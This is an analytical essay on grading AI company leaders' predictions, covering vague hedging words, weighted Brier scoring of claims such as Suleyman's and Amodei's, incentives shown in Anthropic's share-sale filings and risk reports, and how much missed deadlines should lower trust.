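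The economy may also be harder to forecast than AI's abilities. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI succeeded mainly by extrapolating steady trends in the technology. *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, correctly predicted that chatbots would become agents and was roughly right about the size of the largest training run of 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo expects such forecasters to do worse as politics and economics start to affect AI development more.

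### A fair test

Comparing scores from different questions can mislead even when every score is calculated correctly. Suppose two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but one answers questions where the true chance is 90% and the other answers questions where it is 50%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, so the first looks far better even though both are equally well calibrated.

Forecasts by company leaders and outsiders are even harder to compare. LEAP's panellists gave numbers for exact benchmarks, while Amodei and Altman made remarks about "the code" and "the workforce". LEAP's headline forecast is the median of hundreds of answers, which smooths out individual errors, while a leader's remark is one person's opinion on one day. *AI 2027* describes the single course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's because they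 thought delays were more likely than early arrivals.

The Sage survey shows that a better comparison is possible. A fair test would ask company leaders and outsiders the same questions in the same week, and both groups would answer with probabilities or with low, middle and high estimates. Someone from neither group would choose the questions and write the resolution criteria. About half the questions could cover benchmarks and the rest real work, such as AI's share of merged code at five named companies or the share of multi-day tasks that agents complete unaided. Each leader would also answer questions about rival companies, whose results they can't influence.

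The organisers would need at least forty fairly independent questions to detect modest differences in skill, which probably means running the test for several years. They could keep the leaders' answers sealed until the deadline, so that nobody could use them to promote a product or learn a company's secrets. They should also enter a forecast that simply extends past trends, because neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament beat simple algorithms. AI systems could compete as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best of them were probably as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of general forecasting.

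## How does vague wording change the score?

In forecasting surveys, respondents give a number for a defined event. Company leaders mostly make predictions in ordinary language in interviews and posts, so graders have to fill in the missing details. How a grader fills them in can determine whether a prediction is scored as right or wrong.

| What the claim leaves out | Example | What the grader has to decide |
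|---|---|---|
| A probability | Altman: agents "may" join the workforce | Whether "may" means 10%, 50% or no number at all |
| A quantity | Altman: agents "materially change" output | How large a change is material |
| A population | Amodei: AI writes 90% of "the code" | Whose code counts |
| An observable endpoint | Musk: AI "smarter than any human" | What event would show that AI is smarter |

A missing probability affects the size of the penalty but not whether the prediction came true. AI was not writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code in September 2025, whatever Amodei meant by "I think", but his Brier score is 0.42 if he meant 65% and 0.81 if he meant 90%. Ambiguity about the quantity, population or endpoint can change whether the prediction counts as true. A claim with two plausible quantities, three populations and two endpoints has 12 versions, and the speaker's defenders can call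 it correct if any one of them comes true.

The people who collect claims introduce some of the vagueness. Taylor, posting as jessicata, quoted a forecaster as saying "I believe" that a small model that learns continuously would match GPT-4 within six months. The forecaster replied that the original post included a probability of about 75% and a deadline of 1 February 2026.

### What people hear in "may" and "probably"

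In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%.

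Because the attack never came, someone who meant 20% would have a Brier score of 0.04. Someone who meant 80% by the same sentence would have a score of 0.64, which is 16 times as large.

Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. "May", "might" and "could" would mean only that an event was possible but not certain. Some of his colleagues laughed at the idea, and one objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision.

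In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what percentage each of 41 expressions conveyed. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common answer.

| Expression | Kent's meaning | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of that answer |
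|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | About 93% | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | About 75% | 75% | 90% |
| May | No odds | 50% | 73% |
| Expect | About 75% | 80% | 64% |
| Could | No odds | 50% | 60% |
| Believe | About 75% | 70% | 55% |
| Serious possibility | Kent wanted to ban it | 60% | 49% |

The analysts largely agreed on what "probably" meant, but not on "expect", which Anthropic used about powerful AI, or "believe", which Altman used about agents. The policy officials tended to assign lower probabilities than the analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among officials. Both groups read such phrases for a living, so podcast listeners would probably disagree more.

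Some of the apparent agreement about "may" comes from how Wark recorded the answers. When someone marked a range of percentages, Wark recorded the midpoint, so a person who thought a word could mean anything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. By Kent's definition, "may" gives no odds, so nobody can score the remark. But people do hear odds in the word, and a listener who heard 50% would give Amodei a Brier score of 0.25, because the prediction didn't come true.

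Respondents agreed even less about quantities. Four in ten refused to put any range on "many", and the most common answer from the rest was 10 to 1,000. They also disagreed about dates. "Next few years" meant two to three years to 19% of respondents, two to four to 30%, and two to five to 34%. An outcome predicted for the "next few years" could therefore arrive on time for one listener and a year or two late for another.

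### Why "could" is hard to get wrong

Kent thought analysts used vague expressions partly to sound definite without being held responsible for what they said. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has made a similar argument about pundits. Someone who says that a war "could" break out can claim foresight if it does, or deny having made a prediction if it doesn't.

Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics for numerical probabilities so that he could score their forecasts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than chance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss an open letter from 2010 in which economists and commentators warned that the US central bank's asset purchases risked inflation. High inflation did not follow in the next few years, but the letter gave no probability, amount or deadline, so its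 signatories could still say they had been right.

"Could" can be an honest choice of word when a speaker has no estimate of the odds. Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and Altman may have had no figure in mind for agents. But if "may" protects a speaker from blame when the event does not happen, it is fair to give the speaker little credit when it does.

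### Scoring all the readings

Graders usually pick one reading of a vague claim and score that. They can show more of the uncertainty by scoring several:

1. From the speaker's words and their context, list the readings that a reasonable listener could take away.
2. Give each reading a weight for how likely it is to be what the speaker meant, so that the weights add up to 100%. Do this before checking what happened.
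3. Choose a range of probabilities that the hedge word could stand for, and weight those too.
4. Decide whether each reading came true, and work out the Brier score for every combination of reading and probability.
5. Report the weighted average together with the best and worst scores.

In symbols, if reading *r* has weight *w* and outcome *o*, and probability *p* has weight *v*, the weighted score is:

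Σ *w* × *v* × (*p* − *o*)²

The log score can replace the Brier score, but a single reading in which the speaker seemed certain could then dominate the average.

### Suleyman's "infinitely long time horizons"

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made a claim that suits this method. In *Will AI Save Humanity or End It?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast What Now with Trevor Noah, he described an AI that could "take actions over infinitely long time horizons". He then said, "I think that we basically have that by the end of next year."

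Suleyman's claim has a clear deadline, but most of the rest is vague. "I think" gives no probability, "basically" leaves room for falling short, and he didn't say what kinds of action he meant. The claim can't be tested literally, because nobody can observe an infinitely long task being completed. Taylor's list omits "I think", which makes the claim sound more certain.

The context of Suleyman's prediction helps in weighting the possible readings. He was contrasting future AI with the models then available, which he said could not lay out a plan over time. His modest example of planning was a person going home by getting up from a chair, opening the door and getting into a car. That supports a lenient reading, in which AI only has to keep going through a long chain of steps. He also spoke of "perfect" predictions over very long periods, which supports a stricter reading.

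A second interview counts against the strictest reading. In Silicon Valley Girl's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (November 2025), Suleyman called human-level performance at most tasks "quite likely in the next five years". He is unlikely to have said that if he expected AI to handle jobs of any length as well as a person by the end of 2026.

UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that he sounded bolder in February 2026, predicting that AI would take over white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. A grader should not use that later remark to interpret the earlier one, because he may have changed his mind.

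The weights below are illustrative, and another grader could reasonably choose others. They also don't make for a fair test, because anyone setting them in December 2026 already knows how AI has developed.

| Reading | Illustrative weight | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: an agent can pursue one goal for as long as it needs to without losing track | 40% | Met |
| Middle: an agent can usually finish tasks that would take a person a week | 35% | Met on METR's tests |
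| Strict: an agent handles long, open-ended jobs as dependably as a good employee | 25% | Not met |

The evidence for the lenient reading comes from early users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent's run. The testers were enthusiasts, and an agent can stay coherent while doing poor work, but the lenient reading requires only that the agent keep going.

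For the middle reading, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found in its November update that recent models could complete tasks that take people about a working week. The length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The strict reading fails on two kinds of evidence. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR asked AI to design new tests of AI, a job that needs judgement, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

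Kent would have put "I think" with "probably", at about 75%. Because Wark's analysts disagreed so much about "believe", a range from 60% to 90% seems reasonable, with equal weight on 60%, 75% and 90%. The first two readings came true and together have a weight of 75%. If "I think" meant 60%, the weighted score is:

(0.75 × 0.16) + (0.25 × 0.36) = 0.21

| Meaning of "I think" | Brier score if the reading came true | Brier score if it did not | Weighted score |
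|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |

Suleyman's average score is 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% to everything. His score ranges from 0.01 in the best case to 0.81 in the worst. This range is more informative than the average because it covers most of the scale, whereas a precise claim with a stated probability would have only one score.

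The middle reading affects the average here much more than the meaning of "I think", which barely changes it. Naam found that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than on tests, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. If the middle reading is about work inside companies, it fails, and Suleyman's weighted score nearly doubles to 0.38. A grader who kept METR's result but took "infinitely" more seriously, giving the strict reading a weight of 60%, would also get 0.38.

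With either of those choices, he scores worse than someone who always says 50%. We can conclude only that his forecast was somewhere between fairly good and poor, depending on what he meant.

### Choices that graders dispute

Graders often say they will read a claim charitably, but they can disagree about which reading is charitable. Greenblatt thought he was helping Amodei by applying the 90% prediction only to Anthropic. A commenter on Taylor's list doubted this, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine work than at a company building something new. But the commenter acknowledged that Anthropic has extra reasons to use its own product. The figures that Google and Anthropic later released suggest that Greenblatt's choice did help Amodei, but he could not have been sure of that in advance.

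The same commenter noted that Amodei was discussing jobs at the time, and suggested that he might have meant 90% of "economically useful code". Taylor also rejected a simple count of lines, because anyone can write a script that generates huge numbers of them. Both readings are defensible, but graders may choose the lenient one for speakers they like and the strict one for speakers they don't. A written list of weights makes this bias easier to spot.

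The score also depends on how graders treat vague claims. Suppose a leader makes ten predictions, of which two are clear hits, two are clear misses and six are too vague to grade. Leaving out the vague ones gives a hit rate of 50%, counting them as misses gives 20%, and accepting the most generous reading of each could give 80%. In the New York Times's review of Musk's business goals, leaving out goals with unclear outcomes nearly doubles his on-time rate.

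Counting vague claims as misses penalizes vagueness, but it also treats unclear claims as if they were false. Leaving them out is more accurate, but speakers then face no penalty for being vague. A better record would leave vague claims out of the hit rate and list their number beside it, for example "two hits, two misses, six too vague to score".

The score also depends on who grades the prediction. OpenAI itself judged that it had built its research intern, and Amodei declared his own code prediction true. But self-graders are not always lenient. Taylor marked one of her own forecasts as false, and Jack Gallagher described the result of his forecast about training algorithms as "more mixed than I expected".

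Another reader of her list suggested a program that would gather and grade the predictions of about 100 prominent commentators. This would save a lot of work, but whoever built it would still have to decide how it should interpret "the code" or "smarter". Splitting the job between two people would help more. One could decide how to interpret the wording and set the weights using only the transcript, and the other, without seeing the weights, could check what happened.

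### Why precise speakers look worse

A well-calibrated leader who makes ten precise predictions at 70% will get about three of them wrong, and critics can quote those three for years. A leader who says that ten things "could" happen will have no clear misses, even with less insight into AI.

The weighted method reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose Suleyman privately meant the strict reading, at 75%. If he had said so, he would have scored 0.56, so the vague wording improves his score to 0.19. If he meant the lenient reading, the vague wording worsens his score from 0.06 to 0.19. Vagueness therefore makes a bad forecast look better and a good one look worse. Someone who expects a public miss to hurt them more than a public hit would help them will want to be vague.

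Greenblatt feared that his criticism of Amodei would add to this incentive, so in his post for Redwood Research he proposed to go out of his way to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions. He wanted them to make many predictions that others can judge, and to admit when those predictions fail. He thought the most useful predictions would be for about three to 12 months ahead and concern something more meaningful than lines of code, such as which software tasks AI can do by itself or how much it speeds up a company's engineers.

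Praise for a prediction should come when the leader makes it, before anyone knows the result, so that it doesn't reward luck. It also shouldn't depend on precision alone, because a leader could earn praise for exact predictions that nobody doubts, such as a 99% chance that next year's models will score higher than this year's. Comparing each forecast with an outsider's probability on the same question would reveal these predictions, because a leader who gives about the same probability as the outsider gets about the same log score.

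Praise is also a weak incentive compared with the threat of a headline about a failed prediction. Journalists could do more by asking for a number during the interview. If Froman had asked Amodei how confident he was about "three to six months", and whose code he meant, most of the later argument would have been unnecessary.

### What a well-made claim contains

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year is a good example of clear wording. It had a named measure, a date and a range, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Because its meaning was clear, she could see by March that it was too low.

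Even so, her forecast may be hard to grade because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. A forecaster should therefore say which version of a test counts and how the forecast will be graded if the test changes.

Suleyman has made a more checkable claim. Boys Who Cried AI's *Mustafa Suleyman* records his 2023 proposal for a "modern Turing test", in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months, largely on its own. He expected an AI to pass within five years. The sums are easy to check, but "largely" is not, and he set no limit on the number of attempts. If 10,000 people each gave an AI $100,000 to gamble with, some would end up with $1 million by luck.

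His claim about long time horizons needs a measurable standard of reliability. "Always succeeds" won't do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to its measure, explains that testing for a 99% success rate would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. A 50% rate is easier to measure. The claim also mixes two things that a forecaster should predict separately, performance on tests and performance at work. With invented probabilities, it could become:

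- By 31 December 2026, METR will report that a publicly available model completes software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours at least half the time, on the version of its tests in use that day. Probability: 75%.
- By the same date, AI agents will complete, without human help, at least half of 100 week-long tasks that an outside evaluator picks at random from the work of three named companies. Probability: 30%.

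If METR's November result meets the first test and the second claim fails, as OpenAI's figures suggest it would, the scores are 0.06 and 0.09. A speaker who had given the second claim 90% would score 0.81 on it and couldn't improve that score by reading the claim more loosely.

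## Do company leaders gain from early dates, and does it show in their forecasts?

Company leaders could give dates that are too early for several reasons, only one of which involves saying something they don't believe. They do have a reason to sound optimistic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a planned public offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The company was selling about 801 million of them itself, so each extra dollar on the share price would bring it roughly $800 million before fees. Investors who expect powerful AI soon should be willing to pay more. Engineers may also be more eager to join, and customers to sign contracts.

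Early dates have drawbacks too. In his Redwood Research post on Amodei's code prediction, Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress, but that its plan for reducing catastrophic risk partly depends on people trusting what it tells them about AI. The company seems to agree that trust matters, since it listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But shareholders would find it hard to punish him for a missed date, because a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters under the voting structure in the original version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

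### Four explanations

| Explanation | Why dates come early | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Leaders give earlier dates than they believe, because they gain from it | Bolder claims in interviews than in legal filings or private documents |
| Selection | People who expect fast progress found these companies and join them | Staff who share the leaders' expectations, even in anonymous surveys |
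| Planning fallacy | Leaders sincerely underestimate how long their own projects will take | Late products, but better forecasts about other companies |
| Private knowledge | Leaders see unreleased models and internal data | Leaders who are right before outsiders are |

Three of the four explanations are reasons an early date might be wrong, but private knowledge is a reason it might be correct.

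Selection can produce a large error even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten engineers estimate that AGI will take 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 years, and the true answer is their average, 16.5 years. Only the three who expect it within ten years start AI companies. Their average estimate is six years, which is 10.5 years too early.

The standard evidence for the planning fallacy comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted about 34 days and took about 56, a slip factor of 1.6. People did not make the same mistake when they predicted how long others would take. If AI leaders are like these students, they should be worst at predicting their own companies' work.

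### How well do other executives forecast?

Executives can be badly overconfident even when they have nothing to sell. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed the finance chiefs of US companies every quarter for ten years and collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the stock market's return. Each forecast was a range that was meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but the return fell inside it only 36% of the time.

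If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle. A range that catches 36% of outcomes extends only about 0.47. The finance chiefs' ranges therefore needed to be almost three times as wide:

1.28 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.7

The ratio is rough because forecasts from about 40 surveys share the same few market outcomes. But the finance chiefs had little to gain by misleading researchers about the stock market, so promotion is an unlikely cause. Those who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' prospects.

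A forecaster can give too narrow a range around a late date as well as an early one, so the study helps to explain the certainty of phrases such as Musk's "for sure" and Weil's "no question" more than it explains why their dates were early.

Incentives do matter when executives forecast their own companies' profits. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2005) studied earnings forecasts by managers with different incentives. For example, a company in financial trouble may gain from sounding optimistic, while one with few competitors may prefer to sound pessimistic to avoid attracting more. The study found that managers were more willing to bias their forecasts in their own favour when investors would have had trouble detecting it.

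Investors can check a profit forecast within months. Claims about AGI take years to check, and outsiders may never see the data behind a claim about a company's internal work. Based on Rogers and Stocken's evidence, these last two kinds of claim are the most likely to be promotional.

### What US securities law allows

US courts generally reject lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit against Musk by investors in the cryptocurrency dogecoin, describing his enthusiastic posts about it as "aspirational and puffery".

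More specific predictions can fall under a safe harbour that the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created for companies that already report regularly to the securities regulator. Investors generally can't win damages over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

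The safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, such as the one Anthropic was planning. Buyers can also sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But courts can count specific warnings in a company's favour, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis.

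An interview carries less legal risk, though a private company's leader can still be liable for fraud. Investors who sue over an interview remark usually have to show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless.

Because of these rules, a difference in tone between a leader's interviews and the company's filings is weak evidence of promotion. A leader who fully believes an early date will still sound bolder on a podcast than in a document that lawyers have edited. A contradiction would be much stronger evidence, such as a leader predicting AGI in 2027 while the company's filing or budget assumed 2035.

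Investors can sue a company over future profits it promises in a filing, but the company protects itself by warning them about dangers. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to mention any risk it could think of, including that its AI was advancing very quickly.

### Anthropic's filing and its leaders' claims

A fair comparison should use remarks from before the share sale began. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale. After that, its leaders had to be careful about what they said publicly, because the regulator can treat publicity as part of the offer. Google, for example, added the text of its founders' Playboy interview to its prospectus when it was preparing to sell shares in 2004.

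Anthropic's leaders had made many bold claims by then. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that "we will have" AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, Gizmodo reported. In May 2026, shortly before the draft filing, Jack Clark predicted that AI would work with people to make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months. According to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*, he also expected companies run only by AI to be earning millions of dollars within 18 months.

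| Subject | Leaders' public remarks | Anthropic's filing and its amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code | Amodei, October 2025: it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% within Anthropic | More than 90% in September 2026 |
| AI speeding up AI research | Clark, May 2026: AI will be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028 | 2 November 2026: AI-driven progress "may imminently meet" a company threshold; 10 November: it has met it |
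| Danger | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

The row on code fits promotion best. Amodei gave the 90% figure about 11 months before the month for which the company reported it to investors. The planning fallacy can't explain that, because he was describing the present, not predicting how long something would take. Selection can't explain it either, because expecting fast progress is no guide to what share of last month's code came from AI. He was either promoting the company or being careless, perhaps by generalising from the teams that used Claude most.

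Anthropic's filing was not noticeably more cautious about AI research than its leaders' public statements were. The threshold comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. Cotra explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Doubling the rate of progress is a much smaller step than AI designing its own successors, so the filing is compatible with Clark's forecast.

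The wording became stronger within two weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sentence about "imminently" meeting the threshold was new in the 2 November amendment. Eight days later, Anthropic wrote in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had thus made a forecast about its own future models in a document that the safe harbour did not protect. That suggests the forecast was sincere, but making it may not have taken courage, since METR had published its estimate of the acceleration on 5 November and leaving out an important risk can also lead to lawsuits.

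The filing is vaguer about danger than Amodei is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the October version played down the danger and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. But he also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that the company expected to lose to rivals without it. Anthropic evidently toned down its description of the threat to humanity more than its expectations of progress. This is consistent with promoting the company to investors, who would like fast progress and dislike catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the expectations are false.

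Anthropic's spending is harder to dismiss as talk. Rijo reports that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate:

895.4 ÷ (17.0 × 4) ≈ 13

A company that privately expected slow progress would take an enormous risk by signing these contracts. But the contracts don't show when the company expects powerful AI, because they run for many years and could pay off if AI merely sold well.

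Anthropic may even have planned too cautiously. That quarter, it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than in its long-term ones, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. If its leaders had foreseen that much demand, they would presumably have tried to sign cheaper contracts earlier, although suppliers might not have had the capacity.

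### The August risk report

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of two in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), but allowed in the private version that the figure might be higher. If leaders mainly wanted to exaggerate progress, the public version should have been the bolder one.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", but still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low.

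The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and an honest person could have written either version. But Anthropic published the less impressive one while it was preparing to sell shares and had evidence that its research was accelerating, which counts against the view that it always exaggerates. It had made a similar mistake before. In its review of the February report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

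Anthropic did have a reason to prefer "less than two". Rijo notes that crossing the threshold can trigger extra safety rules, which a company might want to postpone. A broader version of the promotion account would be that leaders say whatever is convenient, claiming more progress when they talk to customers and less when progress brings obligations. That version fits both the code claim and the risk report, but it is harder to disprove because a critic can usually find a motive after the fact. To test it, someone would have to write down whether each document should overstate or understate progress before reading it.

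Anthropic's response to METR doesn't fit simple promotion either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded cautiously to the outside finding that the company was moving twice as fast. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence behind METR's finding to avoid helping competitors. A company that only wanted to look fast would have published more of it. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the claim, and Rogers and Stocken found the most biased forecasts in that situation.

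Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts such calls with the company's reported acceleration. His call doesn't show what his motives were, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

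Leaders have more to gain from publicity than most of their employees. If leaders were only promoting their companies, their staff's expectations should be closer to the public's. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic published surveys of its staff and of US adults, both from August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

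The survey has weaknesses. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, many employees presumably own shares, and Anthropic ran the survey and chose to publish it. Still, a few executives could not account for a figure as high as 91%, so belief in rapid progress is clearly normal inside the company.

Either selection or private knowledge would produce this result. People who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to apply to Anthropic, and its staff work with unreleased models. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about the trend. Employees could have learned about the trend from internal data or believed in it before they were hired.

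Events since August favour the staff. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so this doesn't strictly settle the question, but it makes the public's 39% look low.

The survey explains less about Anthropic's most aggressive date, which is early 2027 for powerful AI. A Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a much easier target, and in late 2025 Greenblatt knew of nobody at the company except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI by early 2027. Those two leaders were bolder than their colleagues, possibly because they were promoting the company, or because starting an AI company selects for even more confidence than joining one does.

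### Which explanations survive

Promotion could still explain why company leaders make loose claims about the present and are slow to make corrections, but it is a poor explanation for their dates. Anthropic spent heavily in expectation of growth, repeated its view of AI research in a legally risky document, and was more cautious in its public risk report than in the private one. This makes it unlikely that its leaders privately expect slow progress, though it doesn't prove that they believe their exact dates. The evidence is mostly about Anthropic, so it can't rule out that Musk or Altman chose their dates for promotion.

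The planning fallacy fits late products, including Musk's robotaxis and Isomorphic's drug trials. It doesn't fit Amodei's prediction about code, which was less wrong for Anthropic than for Google or the world as a whole. OpenAI's prediction of "very small discoveries" is a clearer exception, because OpenAI underestimated its own models.

Private knowledge may explain why company leaders predicted the acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz argues that people at the companies were already "shouting from the rooftops" about it, while METR's own team did not expect it. He notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a document released with its model Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Adding unreleased models to the data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only public models could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration.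 But private knowledge is less helpful for predicting events that depend on other people, such as how quickly businesses adopt agents.

Selection probably plays a part too, but the existing evidence can't separate it from private knowledge. A company could test this by surveying new employees before they see any internal data and again six months later. Selection is the better explanation if they already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they arrive, and private knowledge is the better explanation if they come to expect one only after seeing the data.

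Separating promotion from sincere error would take internal documents from the time of each prediction, such as budgets and hiring plans. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. He wants legislators to see METR's full report and find out what Amodei really thinks.

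## How much should missed deadlines lower trust in leaders' AGI dates?

If a leader's errors follow a pattern, we can correct for them without knowing what caused them. This table combines the main claims that already have an outcome, from both company leaders and their companies. "At least" marks events that had not clearly happened by early December 2026.

| Speaker | Claim, in brief | Deadline | Verdict | Slip factor |
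|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Missed | 2.3 to 3 at Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partial hit | Below 1 for programming, at least 1.9 for output in general |
| Kevin Weil | ChatGPT runs people's errands | End of 2025 | Depends on the reading | Below 1 for a first version, just over 1 for everyday use of such agents |
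| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed | At least 1.5 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI-designed drugs enter trials (a hope) | End of 2025 | Missed | About 2 or more |
| Dario Amodei | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen on time | At least 1.7 |
| Jason Clinton | AI employees start work on company networks | April 2026 | Probably missed | 1.3, or at least 1.6 |
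| OpenAI | An automated research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | About 1 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | AI writes most code for Meta's AI work | October 2026 | Probably a hit | Probably 1 or less |
| Sam Altman | AI has novel insights | End of 2026 | Hit | About 0.9 |
| OpenAI | AI makes "more significant discoveries" | 2028 | Came early | About 0.25 |

The median slip factor is about 1 on lenient readings of the claims, which means the typical claim came true on time, and at least 1.5 on strict readings. The table leaves out Musk's goals for Tesla and claims that are still open, including Anthropic's date for powerful AI.

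### What one miss is worth

Suppose a listener has two theories about a leader. On one, the leader is calibrated, so an event given a 65% chance fails to happen 35% of the time. On the other, the leader is so over-optimistic that such events fail 85% of the time. A miss is more likely on the second theory, by a factor of about 2.4:

0.85 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.4

A hit favours the first theory by a factor of about 4.3:

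0.65 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 4.3

A hit counts for more because this over-optimistic leader is so rarely right. To update, the listener multiplies the odds by the factor for each independent result. Starting from even odds gives these figures:

| Evidence | Odds that the leader is over-optimistic | As a probability | Chance that the next 65% claim comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 40% |
| One miss | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 30% |
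| Three independent misses | 14 to 1 | 93% | 18% |
| Three independent misses and one hit | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | 27% |
| One hit | 1 to 4.3 | 19% | 56% |

The 85% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the over-optimistic leader's claims failed half the time, one miss would raise the probability to only 59%.

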